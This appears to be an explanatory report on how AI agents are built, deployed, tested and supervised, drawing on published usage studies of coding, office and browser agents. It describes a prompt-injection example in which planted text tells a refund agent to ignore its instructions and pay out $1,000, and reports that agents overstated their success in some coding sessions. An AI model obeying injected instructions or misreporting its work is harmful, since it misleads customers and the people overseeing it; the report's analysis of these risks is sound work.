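# AI agents in use: which ones are deployed and how they are tested before and after release

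## What an AI agent is and how it reaches users

An AI agent is an AI model equipped with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages, in pursuit of a goal. When a customer asks about returning a purchase, an agent can look up the order, register the return and start the refund, whereas a chatbot explains the rules. According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), models the public knew as question-and-answer chatbots have begun over the past couple of years to write and run code, manage files and complete tasks across several applications. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also warns that with less human oversight, an agent has more room to misread what its user wants.

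An agent has four parts. The model is a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The scaffold, which some developers call a harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and runs it step by step. Tools are functions that the scaffold can carry out, such as searching a database or clicking a button on a web page. Permissions determine which of those functions run automatically, which need a person's approval and which the scaffold blocks. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists only the model, tools and instructions. This report treats permissions as a separate part because two agents with the same model and tools can do very different amounts of damage if only one can pay out money without approval.

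To use the order database, the model writes a tool call, which is text that names a tool and supplies the details the tool needs. The scaffold decides whether to run the call, so the model never accesses the database directly. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* explains that in the company's software for building agents, the model receives a rejection message when a call is blocked, and then typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

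### The agent loop: a refund, step by step

Agents work in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold assembles a prompt from the instructions, the list of tools and the user's message, and sends it to the model. If the model returns a tool call, the scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a message for the user without a tool call. Developers can also cap the number of rounds or the money spent, though in Anthropic's software neither cap is on by default.

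A test task shows the loop at work. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a simulated shop in which a second language model plays the customer. One customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle that cost $54.04 and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop's policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. If she can have only one of the two, she wants the one that saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. A successful run could go like this:

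1. The scaffold sends the model the shop's policy, the list of tools and the customer's first message.
2. The model calls a tool that finds a customer by name and postcode, and the scaffold returns her customer number.
3. Further calls fetch the order and the prices of other pet beds and chairs. From the results the model works out that the return would save her $54.04 and the exchange $41.64.
4. The model writes to the customer with both figures and asks which she prefers. This message contains no tool call, so the loop pauses until she answers.
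5. She chooses the return. The model calls the return tool with the order number, the item number and the payment method for the refund, and the order's status changes to "return requested".
6. The model confirms the return in a closing message and stops. For cases it cannot settle, it has a tool that transfers the customer to a human employee.

Each step can fail. The model can misinterpret the request, misread the order record in step 3 and quote the wrong saving, or name the wrong item or card in step 5. The shop's software catches some of these mistakes. For example, it returns an error if the payment method is not in the customer's profile. Other rules appear only in the policy document, and nothing stops the model from breaking them. If the model registers the exchange first, it uses up the one change allowed on the order, and the customer loses the better option. The run can also end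 before the whole request is done.

An attacker can deliberately make an agent fail through prompt injection, which is text planted in a page, file or message that the agent reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. In an example from OpenAI's guide, a customer message tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions and refund $1,000. The same words could appear in a product review that the agent fetches in step 3, where no employee would see them. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* calls such attacks "common and dangerous". Testers measure an agent's resistance by the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that make the agent do what the attacker wanted.

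How often each kind of failure occurs is harder to establish, because estimates depend partly on who sorts the failures. Yao and colleagues examined 36 failed retail runs by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They attributed 55% to wrong tool details or wrong information given to the customer, 25% to wrong decisions under the shop's rules, and 19% to requests left partly undone. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran the same 115 retail tasks with the same model and sorted 39 failures by the first error from which the run did not recover. They attributed a third to missing information about what the customer wanted, a category Yao and colleagues did not use, and about a fifth each to misread tool results and to departures from instructions or the agreed plan. In *FAMA*, Saeidi, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested smaller open models on similar tasks and found that the most common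 failure differs from model to model. These percentages are therefore of little use for judging the agents on sale in late 2026, though the list of weak points remains more relevant.

To find the step that went wrong, someone has to read the trace, the record of an agent's steps, tool calls and results in one run. The retail traces that Barke and colleagues studied had a median length of 36 steps, and annotators needed about 20 minutes for each. The automatic check in τ-bench is much faster. It compares the final database with the correct one and looks for the required figures in the agent's messages. But Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that registered the return without waiting for the customer's consent would pass this check despite breaking the shop's policy.

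A single successful run is also weak evidence of reliability. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k separate tries. For a task with c successes in n tries, the estimate is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The overall score is the average across tasks. An agent that succeeds in six of eight tries at a task scores 75% for k = 1, 54% for k = 2 and 21% for k = 4. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single try, but its pass^8 was below 25%. Pass^8 is the more relevant measure for a shop that handles thousands of returns.

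### Levels of autonomy

The refund agent could work alongside an employee or with nobody watching. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort agents into five levels, L1 to L5, by the role left to the user. Such scales are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea vehicles and to the car industry's levels of driving automation. The table applies the five levels to the refund, with a shop employee as the user.

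| Level | User's role | The refund at this level |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The employee handles the return and calls on the agent for help, such as a summary of the order |
| L2 | Collaborator | Employee and agent divide the work, and the employee can take over any step |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the employee for advice or preferences along the way |
| L4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it meets an obstacle or an action that needs approval, such as a large refund |
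| L5 | Observer | The agent completes every refund; the employee can only read the log or switch the agent off |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has a low autonomy level if its developer makes it consult the user before every action, and a weak one can run unattended on a simple job. They also separate autonomy from the range of actions an agent can take. A program that can only use a calculator, but runs all day without supervision, is highly autonomous but can do little harm. An agent's autonomy level therefore describes how much supervision its design provides for, and a risk assessment also needs to consider its tools and permissions.

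The level also depends on who counts as the user. In the run above, the customer approves the return but nobody at the shop does, so the agent works at roughly L4 for the customer and close to L5 for the shop.

Researchers have proposed two ways to measure an agent's level of autonomy. Feng and colleagues propose running the agent with a person on standby and recording the least help it needs to reach a set success rate. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring the scaffold's code instead, which avoids the cost and risk of running the agent. Feng and colleagues object that this misses how the agent and user interact.

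### Three types of product

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025 and sorts them by how people operate them.

Twelve, including ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code, are chat or command-line agents, which take requests in a conversation or a text terminal. They mostly work between L1 and L3, carrying out a set of actions and then waiting for the next message. ChatGPT Agent, however, ranges from L2 to L4 and needs the user's approval for sensitive steps such as a checkout.

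Browser agents, such as Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, operate web pages by clicking and typing. The Index has five of them. Staufer and colleagues also include agents that control a phone or a desktop computer in this group. They place browser agents at L4 to L5 because the user has few chances to step in once a task has started.

The remaining 13 are enterprise workflow agents, which businesses assemble on platforms such as Microsoft Copilot Studio or HubSpot Breeze. An employee designs the agent at L1 or L2, choosing what triggers it and what it can do. The agent then often runs at L3 to L5, triggered by an incoming email or a changed record rather than by a person. Staufer and colleagues assigned all these levels from public documents and demonstrations, without testing the agents.

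Agents of all three types need connections to outside software. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for these connections. With it, a shop can offer its order database once, through a program called an MCP server, instead of building a separate connection for every agent. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 and a year later donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund that Anthropic, OpenAI and the company Block had founded under the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*, 2025). Model Context Protocol's *MCP joins Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the products that support the standard, and Staufer and colleagues found support in 20 of the 30 agents they studied.

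Tools connected through a shared standard can still be unsafe. Codex runs its own commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can read, change or reach. Bolin notes that this sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers, which have to enforce their own limits.

### Why counts of agents disagree

The definition at the head of this section is close to a broad one that Anthropic adopted for a study of agents in use: an AI system equipped with tools that allow it to take actions. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes a narrower definition, also from Anthropic, under which the model must "dynamically direct" its own process and use of tools. A script that calls a model at one fixed point and then sends an email could meet the first definition but not the second. OpenAI's guide likewise excludes applications that contain a model but do not let it control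 how the work proceeds.

The Index has the strictest test. An agent must reach at least L2, make three or more tool calls on its own, be able to change things on a computer and adapt to new tasks. It must also be a publicly available, general-purpose product that needs little set-up, and it must have either wide public interest or a large or prominent developer. Staufer and colleagues kept 30 of 95 candidates, while a commercial directory they consulted has more than 600 entries. The shop's refund agent meets the broad definition and OpenAI's, but it could not enter the Index because it does only one kind of work and belongs to one company.

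The unit of counting matters as much as the definition of an agent. HubSpot Breeze is a single entry in the Index however many businesses build agents on it. Counting runs is also difficult for a model developer. Anthropic reports that it cannot reliably tell which requests from a customer's software belong to the same agent session. A figure for "deployed agents" is hard to interpret without knowing which systems qualify and whether it counts products, configured agents, users or runs.

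### From model to user

Up to three companies can be involved in building and deploying an agent. The model developer trains the model, the product developer builds the scaffold and sells the agent, and the deployer puts it into use. In the refund example, these might be OpenAI, HubSpot and the shop. Companies typically take an agent through five stages to bring it into use, although they merge or repeat some of them.

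| Stage | What happens | Who is responsible when the companies differ |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the model | Testers measure the model's abilities and its tendency to produce harmful output | Model developer |
| Tests of the finished agent | Testers run the model with its real scaffold, tools and permissions, often in a sandbox | Product developer; deployer for its own rules and data |
| Limited release | A small group uses the agent while staff watch for failures | Product developer for the product; deployer for its own trial |
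| General release | The agent opens to all intended users | Product developer for the product; deployer for where it runs and with what permissions |
| Monitoring | Staff and software check traces, complaints and incidents, and correct or withdraw the agent | Deployer for daily use; the two developers for faults in their own parts |

At release, a developer may publish a system card, a report on the testing and risks of a model or product. A card for the model alone does not cover the rest of the agent built on it. Staufer and colleagues argue that safety-critical behaviour comes from planning, tools, memory and policies as well as from the model. Only four of the 30 agents they studied had their own system card.

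A company that handles every stage itself can coordinate them. OpenAI controls both the model and the scaffold of ChatGPT Agent and can see how people use it, though it has limited control over the outside tools and websites the agent uses. When three companies divide the work, each sees only part of it. In their case study of HubSpot Breeze, Staufer and colleagues note that the platform cannot foresee every use and the business cannot inspect the model's behaviour. If a refund goes to the wrong card, the cause could be a misreading by the model, a fault in HubSpot's template or an ambiguous sentence in the shop's policy, and the shop may be the only company that hears the complaint.

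Developers also explicitly assign some duties to their customers. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* sets out steps for customers to take, such as setting access permissions and keeping data separate. Many enterprise platforms leave the choice of safeguards to the business that builds the agent.

The stages may need to be repeated after release. Feng and colleagues propose certificates for an agent's maximum autonomy level that would have to be renewed whenever the model, tools or environment changed. Ordinary tests need repeating for the same reason. Breeze selects its model automatically, so the shop's refund agent could start to behave differently even if nobody at the shop changed a setting. The shop would find out only if it repeated its tests or read the traces.

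## Coding and office agents: what developers' usage records show

A model developer can analyse millions of tool calls from thousands of customers, because their requests pass through its servers, whereas a shop can read only the traces of its own refund agent. Anthropic and OpenAI both published such analyses in 2026. They give the widest view of what people do with coding and office agents after release, although each company studied agents that it sells.

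Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on two sources. One is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's API, which customers' own software uses to access Claude. Anthropic could examine these calls only individually. The other is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where the company could follow whole sessions.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compared the use of OpenAI's Codex up to June 2026 among people on personal plans, people on business plans, and OpenAI employees. All six authors worked for OpenAI, two of them as paid contractors from business schools. Both companies used language models to sort the records because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the messages.

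*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a third, much smaller collection that outsiders can inspect. It contains almost 18,000 coding sessions, with about 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls, from more than 700 public software projects whose developers agreed to log their work with agents. The sessions cover eight widely used agents, but about 69% of the data comes from Claude Code. People who publish their sessions are early adopters, and the collection contains no private company code, so researchers can use it to check the companies' figures but not to replace them.

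### How many people use them

Two studies report growth in users but not total numbers. The number of people using Codex each week grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026, and the user base of Claude Code doubled between January and mid-February. Neither study measures use of Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, or GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. A later study by Anthropic covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, which shows that at least roughly 235,000 people used it in that period. It also puts average use at 20 hours a week.

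In June 2026, Codex users were still a minority of the people using ChatGPT or Codex. Johnston and colleagues calculated the share of people using either product in the previous 28 days who had used Codex, and the share of output tokens (the short pieces of text a model generates) that came from Codex. The table also shows two measures of how people used Codex in the week before 11 June.

| Measure | Individual users | Organisational users | OpenAI employees |
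|---|---|---|---|
| Active users who used Codex | Under 1% | 17.3% | Almost all |
| Output tokens that came from Codex | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Codex users who used a saved workflow ("skill") | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

Codex's share of tokens is far higher than its share of users because each user generates so much text. In organisations, the average Codex user generated about ten times as much text in Codex as the average active user did in ChatGPT. For individuals, the ratio is about 20 or more. The agent loop partly explains this, as SWE-chat sessions average nearly nine tool calls per user prompt. Codex also attracts people who already used AI heavily.

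The same gap appears within professions. Among engineers on business plans, the average person generated 26.8% of their tokens in Codex, yet Codex accounted for 88.3% of the tokens engineers generated as a group. For legal staff, the two figures were 1.9% and 17.6%. Johnston and colleagues report both kinds of share but rely mainly on tokens, which makes the move to agents look much further along. Token share is a fair guide to where a company's computing bill goes, but it doesn't reliably indicate how many people have changed the way they work, and it doesn't measure the value of the output.

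The figures also depend on how "agent" is defined. In the week before 11 June, 60.3% of turns in Codex and 21.9% of turns in ChatGPT used at least one outside tool, a turn being one user request and the work that follows it. Under the broad definition of an agent, a good deal of agent use therefore happens in ChatGPT, which Johnston and colleagues treat as conversational, and their count of Codex users does not include that use.

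Codex use grew fastest among people who are not developers, though developers still made up much of the user base outside OpenAI. Johnston and colleagues used an automated classifier to sort users by what they asked for. When they compared its labels with the job titles of a small sample of employees, it had classed over 90% of engineers as developers and over 90% of sales staff as general office workers. This result is reassuring about clear cases but less so about mixed ones, such as a marketing analyst who writes a few scripts.

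In January 2026, OpenAI's legal and recruiting staff hardly used Codex, while the company's engineers already did more than half of their AI work in it. By early April, Codex accounted for about 20% of the late-adopting departments' output tokens, and within another month about 75%. OpenAI was running training sessions and collecting feedback at the time, and its employees have no usage limits, so an ordinary law firm should not expect adoption this fast.

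### What people ask agents to do

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's API sample. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for a few percent at most. Anthropic sampled individual calls, so a coding agent that repeatedly edits the same files counts for much more than an agent that answers a customer's question in three calls. Software's share of deployed agents could therefore be much lower than its share of calls. The sample dates from late 2025 and early 2026, before most of the growth in Codex use among office workers.

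In all three groups, the most common Codex tasks also concern software, but writing new code is only one of them. People also used Codex to explain existing code, run tests, manage applications and maintain the systems that build and release software. Baumann and colleagues found a similar pattern outside the companies. In SWE-chat, the most common specific request was to understand existing code or behaviour. These requests made up 18.2% of prompts, while requests to create new code made up 12.1%. In a quarter of sessions, the human wrote all the code that went into the project and the agent helped in other ways.

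Office work makes up a larger part of Codex use inside OpenAI, where employees also applied it to research, planning, recruiting and sales. In other organisations, sales, marketing and recruiting staff used it largely for documents, presentations and spreadsheets. These records sort requests by topic and do not show whether recipients found the resulting work good.

Users also requested longer tasks over time. Johnston and colleagues had GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, estimate how long an experienced person would need for each task without AI. Their sample was 0.1% of individual accounts, drawn from users who let OpenAI train models on their data. The share of active users who sent at least one request estimated to take a person an hour or more rose from 35.4% in December 2025 to 70.2% in May 2026. For requests estimated at eight hours or more, the share rose from 2.1% to 25.6%.

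This is a large change, but the measure exaggerates it somewhat. It records whether a user sent at least one long request during the month, so heavier use would raise the figures even if the mix of tasks stayed the same. Johnston and colleagues also did not measure whether Codex finished the work. They checked GPT-5 mini's estimates against 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and found a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest human solvers. GPT-5 mini can evidently tell hard problems from easy ones, but contest puzzles are a weak test of whether it can recognise office tasks that would take a person a day.

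### How long agents work without a person

Anthropic measured the length of turns in Claude Code, from when Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that it fell because an influx of new users changed the mix of turns, and because people returning from holiday switched from hobby projects to narrower tasks at work.

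The distribution of turn lengths in SWE-chat has the same shape, with a median of about 20 seconds and a 99.9th percentile of 55 minutes for Claude Code. Reports that coding agents now work on their own for nearly an hour therefore describe only about one turn in 1,000 in this data.

Elapsed time is also an awkward measure of autonomy. A faster model, or an agent that splits a job among parallel subagents, would finish the same job sooner and shorten turns without any increase in supervision. Counting actions avoids some of this problem. In an earlier study of its own engineers, Anthropic found that the number of actions Claude Code took before it needed human input rose from about 10 to about 20 over six months.

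Johnston and colleagues measured Codex use by adding up the time that all of a person's agents ran in a day. The median total for OpenAI employees was 2.5 hours on 11 June 2026. At the 99th percentile it was about 71 hours a day, equivalent to three agents running around the clock, and had grown by nearly 88% since 7 April. Totals outside OpenAI were substantially lower, though at the 99th percentile they rose by roughly 25% for organisational users and 50% for individuals. The method counts pauses of up to 30 minutes between responses as running time, so agents were probably waiting for some of these hours.

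Users reach such totals by running several agents at once. During one week in June, 28.6% of Codex users at OpenAI had five or more agents working simultaneously at some point. Outside the company, about a third of users ran more than one agent at once, and most of those never ran more than two. The outside figures are low even though any overlap of more than 30 seconds counted.

### How closely people supervise them

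Claude Code asks the user to approve each action unless the user changes that setting. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step in advance to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

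That is plausible, though the comparison is between different people as well as different stages of experience. The data on approvals and interruptions covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published in February had averaged about five a day. People who used the tool that often may have trusted it more from the start. They may also have attempted harder tasks, which would require more interruptions however they supervised it.

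The API data did not include users' experience levels, but Anthropic could compare easy and hard tasks. Claude judged that a human was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of steps. People therefore watch individual actions less closely on complex tasks, where an early mistake can affect more of the later work.

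#### The 73% and the 0.8%

Across the API sample, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Claude estimated both figures from the surrounding text. When Anthropic's staff checked a sample by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported that no human was involved, but it sometimes reported a human where there was none. For example, it can mistake a customer's message that an agent is sorting for an instruction from a person in charge. The 73% figure is therefore too high an estimate of the human involvement visible in the records.

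The 73% figure could also be too low, because Anthropic cannot see a review that happens outside its systems, such as a bank employee checking an agent's draft in the bank's own software before it goes out. This kind of data cannot show whether the true extent of human oversight is above or below 73%.

Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. Anthropic's example is an email to a customer, so most of these actions may well be harmless. The rate per task is higher than the rate per action. SWE-chat sessions average about 110 tool calls, so at 0.8% a session would include roughly one irreversible action. Coding sessions probably have fewer, because developers can usually restore an earlier version of a file. An agent that mainly sends messages or moves money would have considerably more.

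Anthropic also had Claude score each tool call for risk and autonomy on scales from 1 to 10, and averaged the scores for groups of similar actions. Few groups scored high on both. The riskiest groups included retrieving patients' medical records and moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory. The group with the highest average risk score, 6.0, involved agents planting code to steal access keys. Anthropic thinks many such cases were security tests, but it cannot distinguish tests from real activity or confirm that the cryptocurrency trades in the sample took place. To protect privacy, it also left out groups with too few customers, which could hide rare and dangerous uses.

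#### How often users correct coding agents

People usually correct an agent after it has finished rather than interrupting it. In the Claude Code sessions of SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back after another 45.7%, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. The combined rate of 50.2% hardly varied with how much of the code the agent wrote.

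A language model sorted these prompts too, after the researchers had tested several models against labels from human experts. Pushback is also a broad category, covering both requests to move a button and complaints that a program no longer starts. Most sessions went reasonably well, with 87.5% scoring at least 50 out of 100 for success. The average was 73, but the scores cover only recorded sessions. Baumann and colleagues calculate that the average would drop to 58.6 if users had abandoned a further 20% of sessions without a record and each of those scored zero.

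Independent data contradicts Anthropic on how often Claude Code asks for clarification. Anthropic reports that Claude Code stops to ask more often than people interrupt it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The company presents this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. In SWE-chat, Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues call the low figure surprising. The two groups of users differ, the product changed between the studies, and the researchers may have defined clarification differently. Anthropic's list of reasons for stopping, for instance, includes requests for missing passwords and for approval as well as questions about what the user meant. Anthropic's more flattering figure should be given little weight until someone applies one definition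 to both sets of records.

Users also threw away a lot of code. In SWE-chat, 59.4% of the code that agents wrote survived into the version the developer saved to the project, and people deleted 29.8%. Discarded code is not always waste, since an agent can produce a rough attempt in seconds. The surviving share rose to 65.0% in sessions where the agent wrote practically all the code, a practice known as vibe coding. Baumann and colleagues point out that this could mean the code was better or that users read it less carefully.

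There is some evidence for less careful reading. Semgrep, a program that scans code for known weaknesses, found 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 lines in vibe-coded work, compared with 0.15 in code that human and agent wrote together and 0.12 in code the human wrote alone. Vibe coding also cost a median of $2.71 per 100 lines, against $0.92 for joint work. Its share of sessions still rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in the most recent months. Developers were not assigned to a coding style, so differences between projects may explain part of the gap.

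### The most intensive users: Anthropic's own staff

Anthropic's employees probably use agents more heavily than any other workforce with published figures, except perhaps OpenAI's. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that by August 2026 interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, gives a ratio of 19 to 1 for the research teams.

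Counts of agent hours need the same care as counts of agents. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, says agents overtook humans in March, whereas Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), relaying a Guardian article, gives May. *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, from the Chinese financial news outlet 华尔街见闻, adds that the March total includes both agents that run by themselves and those that employees direct. The August ratio leaves out agents that run by themselves, so it understates the total and isn't comparable with the March figure.

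An hour of agent time is also not equivalent to an hour of human work. One employee in the study described constant pressure to use Claude for everything, and people under such pressure will start agents for work they do not much need. Output rose along with use. Engineers saved about five times as many code changes as they had roughly six months earlier, but this count does not measure how much of that code became finished software.

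Agents at Anthropic are limited by how much time the people in charge of them have. In Claude sessions, the agent spent about 80% of the elapsed time waiting for a human to respond. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, a commentary on the study, the software engineer Hochstein (2026) objects that nobody has shown this waiting matters. An idle agent costs a company little, and keeping every agent busy is not obviously a sensible goal.

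The more serious problem is checking what the agents produce. Wilmers and colleagues worked out how long an employee would need to read a week's output from their own agents, at 250 words a minute. The answers varied enormously by department:

| Department | Hours to read one week of agent output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
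| Engineering and research | 424 |

An engineer at Anthropic would need 424 hours to read a week of agent output, and a week has only 168. At the study's rate of 0.75 words per token, that output is about 8.5 million tokens. Nobody needs to read all of it, because much of it is intermediate work and automatic tests can check code faster than any reader. A lawyer has no such tests for a contract, though, and 26 hours of reading takes up most of a working week.

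Employees have responded by doing more "meta-work" to manage agents, such as writing instructions for groups of agents or building tools to monitor them. Its share of their interactive sessions rose from 10% to 22%, and reached 29% in the infrastructure department. Some have set one agent to review another's output or to sort the requests that agents send to their human supervisor. The requests need sorting because agents are bad at conveying urgency. One engineer compared them to children who ask for a juice box to be opened in the same tone they would use to report a bleeding finger. Hochstein traces this to a long-standing problem in automation research: the agent lacks good information about what the person is doing at that moment, so it cannot judge when to interrupt.

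The study has a conflict of interest. Bot Mutiny reports that researchers who spoke to the Guardian questioned its motives, with Anthropic expected to list on the stock market soon. The 6 to 1 ratio is good advertising for a company that sells agents. The finding about attention is harder to dismiss on those grounds, because it suggests a limit on how much agent work a customer can use.

### Can models handle more autonomy than users grant them?

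Anthropic concluded from the February data that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, which it calls a "deployment overhang". If so, companies could get more from the agents they already have by supervising them less. The claim deserves scrutiny because Anthropic gains when customers delegate more.

The longest turns lengthened smoothly across model releases. If the models' abilities alone determined how long they worked, these turns should have jumped in length with each release. The smooth growth suggests that users were gradually building trust or taking on larger projects, and that the product itself was improving. This is good evidence that ability is not the only constraint, but it doesn't show how much ability went unused, because a long turn can end in failure and Anthropic did not report whether the longest ones succeeded.

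Anthropic also mentions an estimate by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. The longest turns in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures are not directly comparable, because the first is human working time and the second is agent running time. An agent could do a five-hour job in 42 minutes, so the figures do not necessarily conflict.

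Better evidence comes from Anthropic's own employees, whose usage data include some measure of results. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Less supervision clearly did not ruin the work, but the models also improved during those months, and Claude itself judged what counted as success. The figures are consistent with an overhang, but equally consistent with employees reducing supervision at about the rate the agents improved.

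SWE-chat gives reasons for caution. If users have to correct every second response, and the agent seldom asks when it is unsure, then much of the supervision is useful. Baumann and colleagues suspect that agents' independence is growing faster than their ability to recognise when they need help. They also cite an analysis by the research group Transluce, which found that agents oversold their success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions, a small share but one that a user who has stopped checking would be unlikely to notice. However, a developer who corrects an agent after a turn has already let it work alone for that turn, so frequent correction is compatible with longer runs, provided that mistakes are easy to find and reverse at the end.

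OpenAI's employees run far more agents, for far longer, than its customers do, and this is in some ways the strongest argument for an overhang. Johnston and colleagues reason that people with access to the same model would use it in similar ways if adoption depended only on what the model can do. OpenAI's staff also have free use, expert colleagues and tasks close to the technology, and most customers have none of these. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, likewise found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs and workplaces around the technology. Habits and company structure seem to explain a good part of the gap, and those can change without a better model.

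Agents can very likely work for longer, and on larger tasks, than the typical user now lets them. It is much less certain that they can do so without more checking afterwards. At Anthropic, where people have gone furthest in delegating work to agents, they ran short of capacity to check it. Software is also the easiest case, because a developer can run the code and see whether it works. Checking a legal opinion or a diagnosis can take as much expertise as producing one, and Anthropic warns that trust may develop more slowly in such fields.

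An experiment could test the claim directly by giving similar tasks to similar users, randomly assigning close or light supervision, and comparing the quality of the results and the total human time, including time spent on repairs. Neither company's usage study did this. Their records show how much autonomy people chose to grant, and people presumably grant more on tasks where they already expect the agent to succeed.

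## Browser agents and agent tools: what browsing logs and download counts show

The records that Anthropic and OpenAI have published mostly concern software. AI companies have also promoted agents for everyday errands, such as booking a flight, ordering groceries or clearing an inbox. The most detailed evidence on those uses comes from two studies Perplexity has published of its own logs. Perplexity started with an AI search engine and now also sells agents. Counts of the tools that developers publish for agents, and of their downloads, cover a wider range of agents but give much less detail on use.

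### Who used Comet's agent

Perplexity's Comet browser has a built-in agent called Comet Assistant. In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) studied people who used Comet on a desktop computer between its launch on 9 July 2025 and 22 October. Yang works at Harvard University and the other five authors work at Perplexity. They measured adoption across all Comet users, who numbered in the millions. They inferred occupations for a random sample of 100,000 users, and sorted requests by task for another 100,000 drawn from people who had used the agent.

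A query counted as agentic only if the agent took control of the browser or acted in an outside application, such as an email program. Web searches did not count, because they fetch information without changing anything. Comet uses a classifier to predict from the request and the open page whether the user wants the agent. In Perplexity's tests, about 90% of the queries the classifier selected for browser control were correctly selected, and it caught about 90% of those it should have. Yang and colleagues excluded business accounts and private browsing. They also excluded the rare queries that triggered several separate calls to the browser or an application, which may have removed some of the most complex tasks.

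People who got Comet in July each made nine times as many agentic queries as people who got it in October. Many in the July group subscribed to a $200-a-month plan, so they were probably keener users, but they also had up to 15 weeks to make those queries, while the October group had less than three. Per day of access, the July group made a little under twice as many. Perplexity hid the absolute numbers in its charts of agent users, so the study shows which groups used the agent more but not what share of Comet users ever tried it.

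Use was concentrated in rich countries, with a correlation of 0.85 between the logarithms of income per person and agent users per million people. Workers in digital technology made up 28% of agent users, close to their 26% share of all Comet users. Marketing and sales staff used the agent most relative to their numbers. They were 7.2% of Comet users but made 10.5% of agentic queries.

### Searching and buying

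Productivity tasks, such as editing documents and managing accounts or email, made up 36% of agentic queries. Learning and research followed with 21%, media with 16% and shopping with 10%. The most common single task was help with course exercises, at 9.4% of all agentic queries and over a quarter of those from students. It is unclear from the label whether the agent explained the exercise or did it for the user.

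Users seldom asked the agent to complete a transaction, although shopping and travel are the standard examples of what a browser agent is for. The table gives shares of all agentic queries.

| Category | Search or filter | Buy or book |
|---|---|---|
| Goods | 6.43% | Under 0.45% |
| Flights and other transport | 2.55% | 0.26% |
| Lodging | 1.70% | 0.10% |
| Services | 0.56% | 0.21% |
| Restaurants | 0.28% | 0.09% |

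The figure for buying goods is an upper limit, because Yang and colleagues list only tasks that appear in more than 5% of a category's queries, and buying goods is not on the list. Purchases and bookings therefore make up at most about 1.1% of agentic queries. Adding goods to a cart was more common, at 1.77%, which suggests that some people let the agent fill the cart and then completed the purchase themselves. The automatic task labels agreed with the checked labels on 81% of 1,000 queries, so the smallest shares are rough, but the gap between searching and buying is probably too wide for labelling errors to explain.

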